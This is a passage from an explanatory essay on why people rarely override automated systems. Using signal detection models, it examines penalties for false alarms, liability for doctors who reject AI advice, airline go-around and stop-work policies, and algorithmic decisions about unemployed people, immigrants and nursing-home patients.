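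This shift is sometimes correct. Suppose that misses and false alarms are equally harmful and d′ is 2. The best criterion misses 16% of faults when half of all cases are faulty, and 90% when 1% are. Observers in these experiments missed far fewer than that, with miss rates typically rising from about 10% to 30% or 40%. Missing rare faults matters because a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm. An employer who pays for accuracy ignores this difference. If 1% of doses are faulty, a technician who never halts a dose is right 99% of the time, while one who uses the best criterion for the waterworks is right only 84% of the time.

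Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which seems to teach people to expect nothing. Supervisors rarely get such complete feedback, so the effect may be smaller at work than in the laboratory. But the feedback they do get may be skewed the same way. The technician finds out about the doses she lets through, almost all of which are fine, and often never learns whether her stops were necessary.

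Feedback can also move the criterion the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task by Kunar and colleagues in which feedback exaggerated how many cancers people had missed. This made people too ready to report cancer.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, shortening shifts would help an employer more than changing the rewards.

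The effect has proved hard to remove. According to *Individual differences*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that raised the detection of rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also produced more false alarms, as a shift in the criterion would.

The planted faults discussed earlier might offset the tenfold penalty. If the waterworks planted enough harmless faults to raise the overall rate from 1% to about 9%, the odds that a dose is sound would fall from 99:1 to about 10:1, and the technician would go back to catching 84% of the real faults. But removing the penalty would have the same effect without planting hundreds of faults.

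### How far people respond to rewards

The calculations assume that people adjust their cutoff perfectly to what they stand to gain or lose. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) cites several experiments in which people did not easily do this. If the technician moved only halfway to her own best cutoff, she would catch 67% of the faults instead of 44%, and the waterworks' expected cost would be 0.39, still about a quarter higher than without the penalty.

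Experiments on rewards for finding rare targets have had mixed results. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) had people search for three possible targets, some rarer than others. People missed fewer of the rare targets, and found them faster, when rare targets earned more points than when all targets earned the same. But rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. The points gave people entries in a lottery for £25, so a bonus large enough to pay someone's rent could have a much larger effect.

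Hadjipanayi and colleagues also review mixed evidence on whether higher rewards help people detect rare targets. Navalpakkam and colleagues found that higher rewards could restore detection, and that people combined rarity and reward almost ideally, but two other teams found no such benefit. These experiments mostly offered rewards for hits, so they provide less evidence about penalties for false alarms, which people may feel more strongly.

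Unpredictable penalties may also affect whether people override. Lynn and colleagues combine signal detection with economic models of risk, and predict that someone who dislikes risk will avoid the choice with the more variable consequences. They did not test this prediction. If one manager overlooks an unnecessary stop and another fires people for it, a cautious technician may stop less often than she would if each unnecessary stop carried the average penalty.

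### Blame for doctors who reject AI advice

Penalties can also come from outside the organization. A doctor who rejects an AI system's advice may have to defend that decision to a jury. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) used a representative sample of 2,000 US adults to test how potential jurors would judge such a doctor.

Each participant read about a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 milligrams. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. In all four versions, the doctor's choice harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating implied less liability.

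In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German adults, and also German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
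| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the first experiment, going against the AI lowered the doctor's rating by 1.2 points, whichever dose she gave. Going against standard practice lowered it by 0.7 points. Both effects were much smaller among US adults three years later, when disagreeing with the AI lowered the rating by 0.4 points. In the German results, disagreeing with the AI made a significant difference only for the unusual dose among physicians, and only for the standard dose among other adults.

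In signal detection terms, a doctor who follows harmful advice commits a miss, and one who rejects good advice commits a false alarm. The participants generally judged false alarms more harshly. A doctor who wants to avoid a lawsuit therefore has some reason to demand more evidence before she overrides the software. Tobia and colleagues welcome this result as a sign that the law will not discourage doctors from using AI, but it may also discourage doctors from overriding the AI when its advice is wrong.

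No version of the story included a doctor who rejected bad advice and saved the patient, because that patient would have no reason to sue. Courts see cases in which a doctor harmed a patient by following or overriding advice, but almost no successful overrides.

The experiments measured how onlookers judge a short written story, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts, and many claims settle before trial. The experiments also did not test whether doctors change their behavior in response. Tobia and colleagues add that a doctor's legal risk depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed, so a doctor who is confident that the advice is dangerous should still reject it.

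*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that a doctor may be liable either for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice. It cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. It recommends that doctors record their reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation. The records would preserve some evidence of why an override seemed necessary, and requiring them in both cases avoids imposing a small penalty on overriding through extra paperwork.

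### The case for making needless stops cost something

Although penalties for false alarms do a lot of damage, the model does not support sparing supervisors every consequence of an unnecessary stop. A technician who gave no weight to false alarms would halt every dose, and the waterworks' expected cost would be 0.99 per dose, almost as high as with no supervisor.

| Her cost for a false alarm, relative to the waterworks' | Hits | False alarms | Waterworks' cost per dose |
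|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.99 |
| One tenth | 98% | 56% | 0.57 |
| Half | 91% | 26% | 0.34 |
| Equal | 84% | 16% | 0.32 |
| Double | 74% | 9% | 0.34 |
| Ten times | 44% | 1.6% | 0.57 |

Giving false alarms ten times too little weight does as much harm as giving them ten times too much, but only because the best cutoff here happens to lie at the midpoint. In a plant where a needless stop did as much harm as a miss, excessive caution would be the worse mistake.

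Supervisors can also make a good system worse. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives a hypothetical example in which software diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80% correctly. A doctor who replaced the software's diagnosis whenever hers differed would bring the accuracy down to 80%. The article also cites research in which human oversight introduced errors into outputs that had been accurate or fair.

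*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that EU law may lead providers to design systems that encourage people to overcorrect for automation bias. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable supervisors to remain aware of this bias, but it does not give the same attention to the opposite error, relying too little on the system. The paper acknowledges that lawmakers may have chosen this deliberately, accepting some human error to keep decisions in human hands.

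These arguments justify making supervisors consider the cost of a needless stop, which is different from punishing them for it. A technician who dislikes interrupting a town's water supply already considers that cost, and a fine would make her count it twice. The table suggests that a small extra burden does little harm, since doubling the technician's cost for a needless stop raises the waterworks' cost by less than a tenth, but losing a bonus is not a small burden. Stop-work authority and no-fault go-around policies remove penalties of that kind while leaving people's own reasons to avoid needless stops.

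An employer can still act if someone overrides too often, without proving that any particular stop was unnecessary. In the example, a technician with the best criterion halts about 17% of doses, and one who cares a tenth as much about false alarms halts 57%. Over a few hundred doses, the difference would be obvious. A manager could not tell from the rate whether a technician is overcautious or cannot read the sensors well, so the manager should begin by going through some of the stops with her.

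## Stop-work authority and no-fault go-arounds

If the waterworks no longer docks bonuses for needless stops, its technician won't lose money by halting the dosing. But she may still have to explain herself to an annoyed duty manager at three in the morning, and to the day shift that has to restart the plant.

An organization that wants a worker to use her right to override an automated system can do more than protect her pay. It can put the right in writing, so she doesn't have to argue that she has it. It can give her a less disruptive way to use it, such as holding a dose steady instead of halting it. It can promise not to punish a stop made in good faith, send help when she makes one, and tell her afterwards what the check found. Her managers can also deal with the customers and deadlines affected by the delay. If they leave that to her, she still bears the burden of the stop, regardless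 of the written policy.

Airlines, offshore drilling companies and Toyota have each set up a version of this. The best data come from airlines, because flight recorders show how often pilots should have abandoned a landing but did not.

### When pilots should abandon a landing

In a go-around, a pilot who is about to land adds power, climbs away and usually tries again. Most airlines require one if the approach is unstable below a certain height. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit organization, published widely used criteria in 2000. The aircraft should be stable by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or poor visibility, and by 500 feet in clear weather. That means:

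- It is on the correct flight path and needs only small corrections.
- Its speed is between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it.
- It is descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute, unless the crew has planned for a steeper approach.
- The landing gear and flaps are set for landing, and the engine power is suitable.
- The crew has finished its briefings and checklists.

The rule sets the criterion in advance, so a pilot doesn't have to decide on the spot how much evidence of danger is enough. The captain keeps the authority to land anyway. According to AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), the UK Civil Aviation Authority accepts landing in this case only if a specific hazard, such as a fault in the aircraft, makes going around riskier than landing. It does not accept schedule pressure, busy airspace or unease about flying the maneuver as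 a reason.

Pilots rarely follow the rule to go around when an approach is unstable. Only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), the foundation's main study of the problem. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2022) gives the same figure for the United States, where about 3% of all approaches are unstable. Of 10,000 U.S. approaches, then, about 300 are unstable, and about 291 of those end in a landing. Even when the approach was egregiously unstable, crews went around only 16% of the time.

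Most landings from unstable approaches are uneventful, which makes the habit hard to break. The CAA's *Safety Notice SN-2026/008* (2026) reports that more UK crews are landing from unstable approaches and warns that crews and airlines can mistake a lack of bad outcomes for proof that the margin was acceptable. According to the CAA, a later adverse event, such as a hard landing, is 80 to 100 times more likely when a crew continues an unstable approach. If one such landing in 100 went wrong, a pilot who made ten a year would wait ten years, on average, for the first bad result.

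The CAA's ratio is a correlation. Gusty wind can both make an approach unstable and cause a hard landing, so some of these events might have happened however well the pilot flew. The ratio also doesn't compare landing with going around, which is the choice the pilot faces.

Based on a study of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, go-arounds could prevent about 27% of all accidents, a large gain from a decision pilots are already entitled to make. Excursions make up a third of accidents, and according to Blajev and Curtis's summary of the study, a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. Blajev and Curtis's own estimate, that go-arounds could prevent about half of all accidents, is shaky because it applies the 83% to every approach and landing accident, and these make up 65% of the total.

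### Why pilots land anyway

The Presage Group, a research company, surveyed 2,340 pilots worldwide for the foundation's project and asked them to recall their most recent unstable approach in detail. If pilots had both landed from an unstable approach and gone around in the previous five years, Presage randomly assigned them to recall one or the other.

| What the randomly assigned pilots reported | Recalled a go-around | Recalled a landing |
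|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| They were confident in flying a go-around (1–6) | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| They expected the company to support a go-around (1–6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Peer or professional pressure to land influenced them (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Company pressure to land influenced them (1–4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Their company reprimands pilots for go-arounds | 7% | 4% |
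| Their company reprimands pilots for flying unstable approaches | 50% | 45% |

Only the differences in perceived risk and peer pressure are statistically significant. Pilots who landed did so mainly because the approach did not seem dangerous to them. Few pilots in either group thought their airline punished go-arounds, and both groups expected support.

A no-fault policy is unlikely to fix the problem, because it removes a penalty that few of these pilots believed they faced. About half of them also expected no penalty for landing instead of going around. A pilot who expects no trouble either way, and who thinks the landing will be fine, has little reason to go around.

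Random assignment strengthens the comparison because the two groups contained similar kinds of pilots. But it decided only which event a pilot recalled, not what the pilot had done at the time. Pilots who recalled a go-around more often described wind shear (20% against 13%), poor visual references (19% against 10%) and a contaminated runway (12% against 6%), so some of them may have judged the risk to be higher because it was in fact higher.

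Memory is another problem, because pilots who landed safely know that the danger did no harm. The Flight Safety Foundation checked for rationalization by comparing pilots' stated reasons with their detailed recollections, and the two matched closely. But the same pilots gave both accounts after the event, so hindsight could have distorted both.

Communication between the two pilots may matter as much as what either of them thought. Of the pilots who recalled a go-around, 56% remembered somebody prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13% of those who landed. Part of this gap is expected, because a go-around normally starts when someone calls for it. The stronger evidence is that fewer than half of the pilots who landed said the crew had discussed going around, so most crews that continued did so without deciding to. An approach ends in a landing unless somebody speaks up, and a junior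 first officer may find that hard to do next to an experienced captain.

Many pilots also thought the rules were unrealistic, because they felt they could correct their speed and rate of descent as late as 500 feet, even where the policy required the aircraft to be stable at 1,000. Afterwards, pilots who had landed tended to agree that they should not have landed (4.15 on the six-point scale), while those who had gone around had few regrets (1.43).

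### Managers who did not know

Managers cannot back a rule if they don't know that pilots are breaking it. In a second survey, only 32% of 128 airline managers said they knew the industry's compliance rate. Those who gave an estimate put it at 20% on average, about seven times the actual rate. They estimated a higher rate, 34%, for their own airlines.

A few managers may have been right, because a couple of airlines privately told the project that their compliance was close to 100%. But managers who gave a figure from their own flight data reported anything from zero to 100%, which is hard to reconcile with an industry average of 3%. The analysis included only about one in seven people who opened the survey. Blajev and Curtis suspect that these respondents were unusually interested in the subject, so managers in general may know even less.

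The monitoring software adds to the problem. Most airlines require a go-around if the aircraft breaks a single limit, but many set their software to report only approaches that break two or more. Pilots can reasonably conclude that the company does not care about the milder cases. More than a third of the managers said they did not debrief every crew that broke the policy, although some may have left that to a colleague.

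The managers who saw the greatest risk were more likely to have jobs in which they could only make recommendations. They also felt less comfortable raising the subject with senior management. An airline can therefore promise to support its pilots while discouraging the people who would have to provide that support.

### What might change the rate

Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines write down their no-fault policies and make sure that both pilots and managers understand them. Among other measures, they also want airlines to set compliance targets and to follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew. A pilot would then know that someone will notice if she doesn't go around, and that she can explain why without risking her job.

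They expect more from changes in the cockpit. Automatic alerts could be the most effective single measure, because a pilot does not have to interpret them or find the courage to contradict a colleague. Airlines without such alerts can require the pilot who is not flying to announce on every approach, at set heights, whether the aircraft is stable. If that pilot speaks only when something is wrong, silence could mean that all is well, that the pilot has missed the problem, or that the pilot is afraid to mention it.

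The project also proposed a more lenient rule. The crew would set the flaps and landing gear by 1,000 feet and aim to be fully stable by 500, but would have to go around only if the aircraft was still unstable at 300. The limit comes from a worst case in which the aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute with its engines idling. US certification rules assume that climb power may take eight seconds to arrive. In that time the aircraft would lose

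1,500 / 60 × 8 = 200 feet,

which leaves 100 feet to spare. In a simulator test with 30 pilots, moving the decision from 500 to 300 feet made little difference to how well they touched down, while moving it to 100 feet made a significant one.

Air Canada introduced a similar system during the COVID-19 pandemic. It kept the goals at 1,000 and 500 feet, set a new limit of 200 feet, and rewrote its cockpit procedures with pilots' psychology in mind. Its presentation, Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)*, reports 74% fewer landings from unstable approaches. (The rates beside that figure, 1.10 in 2019 and 0.36 later, imply 67%.)

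Much of the drop could come from the new definition. An approach that stabilizes at 250 feet broke the old rule but complies with the new one. The airline's figures for long landings show how large such an effect can be. Between 2021 and 2023, 153 landings touched down more than 3,000 feet along the runway, but only two exceeded the new limit. The other 151 no longer called for a go-around.

Other figures are more encouraging. High-speed landings fell from 1.58 to 0.31, and long flares, in which the aircraft floats above the runway, fell from 3.25 to 1.03. A new go-around limit does not by itself change how fast an aircraft lands. But the comparison has no control group, and Air Canada changed several things at once during a pandemic that also changed air traffic.

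Neither the foundation's surveys nor Air Canada's figures isolate the effect of a no-fault promise. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team found that compliance varied most from one airline to another, which suggests that management matters, but the team could not tell whether training, culture or something else explained the differences. Its follow-up plan, *SE 236* (2024), asked US airlines to review their procedures by the end of 2024 and revise them by mid-2025.

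### Going around has its own risks

Pilots who land from a slightly unstable approach have a serious argument that going around is risky too. A short-haul pilot flies a go-around perhaps once or twice a year, and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years. The maneuver requires quick changes to power, pitch, flaps and landing gear, often while air traffic control is issuing new instructions. One go-around report in ten describes a potentially hazardous outcome, though the true share could be lower because people may be more likely to report the ones that go badly. In data from almost 500,000 flights, which included more than 1,500 go-arounds, crews of single-aisle jets exceeded the speed limit for extended flaps in 2.4% of go-arounds.

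Blajev and Curtis also reviewed 64 go-arounds from published accident and incident reports. The dangerous ones more often involved inexperienced pilots, a late decision or surprise. A pilot who has already considered going around is in a better position than one who has assumed the landing will work out.

An invented example shows why the rule's threshold matters. Suppose that nine in ten unstable approaches are mild and the rest are severe. Suppose also that accidents follow 2 in a million landings from mild approaches, 40 in a million landings from severe ones, and 10 in a million go-arounds, including the second attempt to land.

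| What crews do | Accidents per million unstable approaches |
|---|---|
| Always land | 5.8 |
| Always go around | 10 |
| Go around only if the approach is severely unstable | 2.8 |

With these figures, always obeying a strict rule would cause more accidents than ignoring it. The project's proposal aims for the third row. Pilots already go around more often from egregious approaches, but they still land from 84% of them, so their judgment is a poor substitute for a well-placed limit.

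A no-fault policy is compatible with a selective rule. It protects a pilot whose go-around turns out to have been unnecessary, but it doesn't require her to go around every time.

### Stopping a job

Stop-work authority covers situations that nobody could reduce to a list of speeds and heights. Any worker, including the most junior, may halt a job that he or she thinks unsafe. A typical procedure runs as follows:

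1. The worker tells everyone involved to stop, and they leave the job in a safe state.
2. The worker explains the concern to whoever is in charge.
3. The people doing the job examine the hazard together, with a specialist if they need one.
4. They fix the problem, or establish that there was none.
5. A designated person allows the job to restart and records why.
6. Managers tell other crews what happened.

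Restarting work deserves as much care as stopping it. If the person who decides when to restart is also responsible for the schedule, the worker may have delayed the work by only a few minutes.

The wording of the right also affects how much evidence workers will want before they stop work. US offshore rules let anyone stop work that poses an imminent risk or danger, without fear of reprisal. A worker who is only confused may not think this covers him. Some companies encourage workers to stop for less. An industry witness told Canada's parliament that people had stopped work for reasons ranging from a hazard nobody had seen to being unclear about the operation (openparliament.ca, 2011). One stop concerned the blowout preventer, the set of valves that can seal a well in an emergency. Stopping to ask a question is much easier than declaring that colleagues are putting someone's life in imminent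 danger, and it may happen early enough to prevent an accident.

Even so, stopping a job is harder for a worker than going around is for a captain. The captain can point to a number on the airspeed indicator, while the worker often has only a suspicion and has to voice it in front of a crew that wants to finish. A contractor may also worry that the client will hire someone else next time, and the client's promise not to punish anyone does little to prevent that.

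### The right to stop on the Deepwater Horizon

Workers on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had stop-work authority when oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the rig and exploded on April 20, 2010. The explosion killed 11 people and injured 17.

A few hours earlier, the crew had tested whether the well was sealed. Pressure in the drill pipe kept returning when it should have stayed at zero, a sign that the well was not sealed. People on the rig discussed the reading, settled on a harmless explanation and accepted the test. They went on replacing the heavy drilling fluid, which held back the oil and gas, with lighter seawater. Nobody used the right to stop work, because the people making the decisions believed the test had succeeded.

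In terms of the five steps of an override, they noticed a problem but misdiagnosed it, and a promise of no punishment could not have corrected the diagnosis. A rule like the one for unstable approaches might have done more, for example one that halted work whenever the pressure differed from a value written down in advance. Work could then have resumed only after someone outside the discussion accepted the explanation.

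The US Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists human factors and safety culture among the key issues. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean ran the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well. A worker who wanted to stop the job might therefore have had to hold up another company's operation as well as his own employer's.

After the accident, the United States wrote stop-work authority into its offshore safety rules. The CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) judged the rules' provisions for worker participation insufficient because they did not provide for safety representatives elected by workers or require contractors to take part. The report also examines how stop-work authority affects workers' own liability. One risk is that an employer could tell a worker who failed to use the right that the accident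 was partly his fault.

The board had recommended letting elected worker representatives issue stop-work orders that an employer would have to obey. A representative could act for a worker who was afraid to be seen objecting. In 2017 the board closed the recommendation, mainly because the board had probably sent it to the wrong recipient. CSB (2017) records that the board and its staff still agreed unanimously that stop-work authority and effective whistleblower protection are vital.

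### Toyota's cord

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who has a problem pulls a cord or presses a button. A light shows where the problem is, and a team leader comes over. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that worker's station. That section then stops unless the leader has solved the problem.

Workers pull the cord many times in an ordinary shift, and most pulls do not stop the line. A worker who finds a loose bolt can ask for help without first deciding whether it justifies a delay. That decision passes to someone whose job includes making it and who is close enough to inspect the bolt.

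Pulling the cord at Toyota also reverses the default. Without intervention, an unstable approach ends in a landing and an unsafe job continues. Once a worker has pulled the cord, the line will stop unless somebody establishes that it can continue.

Toyota loses little production time to cord pulls because it plans for them. Suppose workers on one section pull the cord 100 times in an eight-hour shift. If team leaders solve 90 of the problems before the section has to stop, and each of the other ten stops it for a minute, the section loses ten minutes, or about 2% of the shift. A plant with too few team leaders would lose far more time, and its workers would soon learn that pulling the cord mostly annoyed people.

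This system suits car assembly because the work repeats every minute or so, a stopped car is safe, and a half-fitted door can wait. A drilling crew may not be able to leave a well half sealed, and an aircraft cannot pause on its approach to the runway. The waterworks falls in between. Its technician could press a button that holds the dose steady and calls the duty manager. Dosing would then stop after ten minutes unless the manager had checked the water and cleared it.

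### What a low rate of use can show

| | Go-around | Stop-work authority | Toyota's cord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What calls for it | Published limits | A worker's judgment that a job is unsafe | Any problem the worker cannot quickly fix |
| Who bears the cost | The airline, in fuel and delay; the crew, in extra workload | The companies involved, and perhaps the worker's standing | The plant, which plans for it |
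| How often people use it | About 3 in 1,000 approaches | Usually known only as a count | Many times a shift |
| If nobody decides | The aircraft lands | The job continues | After a pull, the line stops |

A company that records five stops in a year may take this as a sign of safe work. The number of stops is

S = N × r × a,

where N is the number of unsafe jobs, r the share in which someone recognizes the danger, and a the share of those in which that person speaks up. If 10 jobs were unsafe, workers recognized half of them and always spoke up, S is 5. If 100 jobs were unsafe, workers again recognized half but spoke up only one time in ten, S is also 5. The second company let 95 unsafe jobs go ahead, and its safety report looks the same as the first one's.

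A rise in the number of stops may likewise mean either that the work has become more dangerous or that workers have become less afraid. A manager who rewards crews for a low count will probably get one, and a quota would encourage people to invent stops.

When workers rarely stop a job, the work may be safe or they may be afraid to speak up. To tell which, a company needs an estimate of how many situations warranted a stop that does not depend on anyone reporting them. Airlines can get this estimate from flight recorders, which show about 30 unstable approaches in every 1,000. Crews go around only three times in 1,000 approaches, so the low go-around rate does not mean that problems are rare. A drilling company could have outsiders inspect a random sample of jobs and compare the hazards they find with the stops workers made. At Toyota, inspectors further down the line find defects that nobody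 reported.

Even a good estimate of N does not separate r from a. The pilots' survey suggests that the main difficulty in aviation is r, since most pilots who landed saw little danger. Anonymous surveys can help separate the two by asking people whether they have ever thought a job unsafe and kept quiet, though the answers will depend on whether people trust that the survey is anonymous.

The waterworks could measure its own N once it has a second chlorine sensor. It would log every time the two readings differ by more than the agreed limit, then compare that count with the number of times the technician stopped the dosing. If she stopped it 3 times out of 100, her manager would need to find out whether she missed the other 97, thought the limit was too strict, or expected to get in trouble for stopping.

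## Overriding algorithmic decisions about people

An official who reviews an algorithm's decision about a person can usually put the file aside until the next morning. But other files are waiting, and her manager may notice how often she disagrees with the software. Either pressure can keep her from using her right to override it.

### Polish job counselors who rarely changed a profile

In 2014, Poland's employment offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Software scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counselor entered the other 16 during an interview. People in profile III, about a third of the total, lost access to nearly all the usual programs. They could not appeal, so their main protection was the counselor's right to change the result.

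Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite labor ministry figures showing that counselors changed 0.58% of profiles, or about one in 170. Many counselors knew they had the right to change profiles, since 49.3% had done so at least once. But while they could leave a profile alone without explanation, to change one they had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software warned them that it recorded every change.

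Counselors also had little time. In 2014 each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. That December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each answer the counselor had to enter. Writing a careful justification took at least as long as interviewing another person.

The override rate understates the counselors' influence, because they also decided which answers to enter. The people they interviewed could not see the answer options. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counselor entered "too much competition" for people whose only problem was having no address. Another approach was to make sure that homeless people ended up in profile III whatever their score. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes similar variety among clerks. Many left the decision to the computer, while others treated the profile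 as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted.

A counselor who chooses her answers to get a particular profile has overridden the software without typing a justification. This may help someone whose situation the questionnaire does not fit. But it leaves no record that anyone could check for prejudice, and the unemployed person never sees the answers, so he cannot contest them.

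It was also hard to say when a profile was wrong. The ministry kept the scoring rules secret until a court ordered their release in 2016. It had adjusted the formula until about 60% of people would fall into profile II and 20% into each of the others, rather than basing it on an estimate of each person's chances of finding work. A counselor who disagreed with a profile was therefore disputing how the ministry had decided to ration its help rather than correcting a prediction.

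*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies four types of factors that shaped how Polish staff oversaw the tool: policy, organization, professionalism and technology. She argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limits that make people rely too much on software.

Poland's government withdrew the profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the ministry had used a regulation to specify which personal data the profiling would use, when only a statute could do so. The ruling was not based on how rarely counselors changed the results.

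### Reasons for rejecting, none for accepting

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases immigration staff should take up and what action to consider. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about it. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give written reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. They also have longer to change a rejection than to change an acceptance, so a hasty acceptance is harder to correct.

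The Home Office describes a tool with much less power. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator on a request for documents, the Home Office sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. An accepted recommendation takes effect only when someone enters the action in another system. The tool does not recommend whether to grant an application or release someone on bail.

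The regulator accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. But it was ruling on which documents the Home Office could withhold, and its notice contains no figures on how often officials reject a recommendation or how long they spend on one. Without them, nobody outside the Home Office can tell whether the extra writing discourages officials from rejecting recommendations.

The formula for the waterworks technician's threshold shows how it could. Let k be the burden of writing an explanation. The official bears it whether her rejection is right or wrong, so the strength of evidence she needs before rejecting becomes

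β* = (1 − p)/p × (C<sub>F</sub> + k)/(C<sub>M</sub> − k),

where p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and C<sub>M</sub> and C<sub>F</sub> are what a miss and a false alarm cost her personally.

Suppose that one recommendation in ten is wrong and that a reviewer's sensitivity (d′), her ability to tell wrong recommendations from sound ones, is 2. She minds accepting a wrong recommendation as much as 10 minutes of extra work, and rejecting a sound one as much as 5 minutes. If she doesn't have to explain her decisions, she rejects about 60% of the wrong recommendations. If she has to spend five minutes explaining each rejection, she rejects only 33%. If acceptances take as long to explain as rejections, she goes back to 60%, because the extra time is the same whichever she chooses.

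The Home Office has a legitimate reason to want officials to explain their overrides, since having to do so may deter them from acting on prejudice. The same reason applies equally when officials accept a recommendation. The Home Office could therefore ask for reasons in both cases, like the records recommended for doctors who use AI, although an official could still paste the same sentence into every acceptance.

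### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pressured medical staff to cut off payments in line with the predictions (KFF Health News, *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege*). The company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and employees who did not follow the predictions closely risked losing their jobs, according to the Online Journalism Awards' description of the full series, *Denied by AI*. UnitedHealth and NaviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide.

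A target of this kind limits the total number of days a case manager can add to the algorithm's predictions. Suppose she has 100 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, or 2,000 days in all. A 1% target lets her add 20 days. If ten patients each need an extra week, she has to cut 50 days from the other patients' stays to meet the target. Each extension she grants makes the next one harder to grant, however strong the medical reasons for it.

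The NaviHealth penalty also differs from the bonus at the waterworks, where the technician lost money only if a stop seemed unnecessary. The NaviHealth target counted every departure from the prediction, so employees could be penalized even for departures that the medical evidence justified.

STAT also reported that UnitedHealth used secret rules to keep some patients, including people with cognitive impairment, from getting rehabilitation at all. An employee's right to extend a stay would not help those patients.

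The estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their complaint alleges that patients who appeal a denial win more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The error rate for all denials may be lower than 90%, because people with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal. But if the 0.2% figure is right, appeals correct very few mistakes.

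In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith go forward. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the contract claim depends on who really made them. The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish how the staff used the algorithm.

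### When more overriding makes decisions worse

Overriding the software more often would have given all these officials more influence over the decisions, but it would have improved the decisions only if they could tell which recommendations were wrong.

If a recommendation is a simple yes or no, every override either corrects an error or creates one. Let o be the share of recommendations that officials override, and h the share of those overrides that correct an error. Accuracy then changes by

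o(2h − 1).

Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time. Officials who override it at random will correct an error in 20% of their overrides.

| Share overridden | 20% of overrides are right | 50% are right | 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58% | −0.3 points | 0 | +0.3 points |
| 10% | −6 points | 0 | +6 points |
| 20% | −12 points | 0 | +12 points |

Polish counselors changed profiles so rarely that even perfect judgment could have raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point. At an override rate of 20%, good judgment is valuable and random judgment is very harmful. If wrongly denying someone care is as bad as wrongly granting it, overrides do more good than harm when more than half of them are right. If wrongful denial is nine times as bad, overriding denials does more good than harm when more than one override in ten is right.

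In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied the quality of judges' overrides of a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. If a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have fled or committed a crime. Because cases are assigned to judges almost at random, the economists could use the behavior of people whom lenient judges released, but stricter judges would have detained, to help estimate what the stricter judges' overrides achieved.

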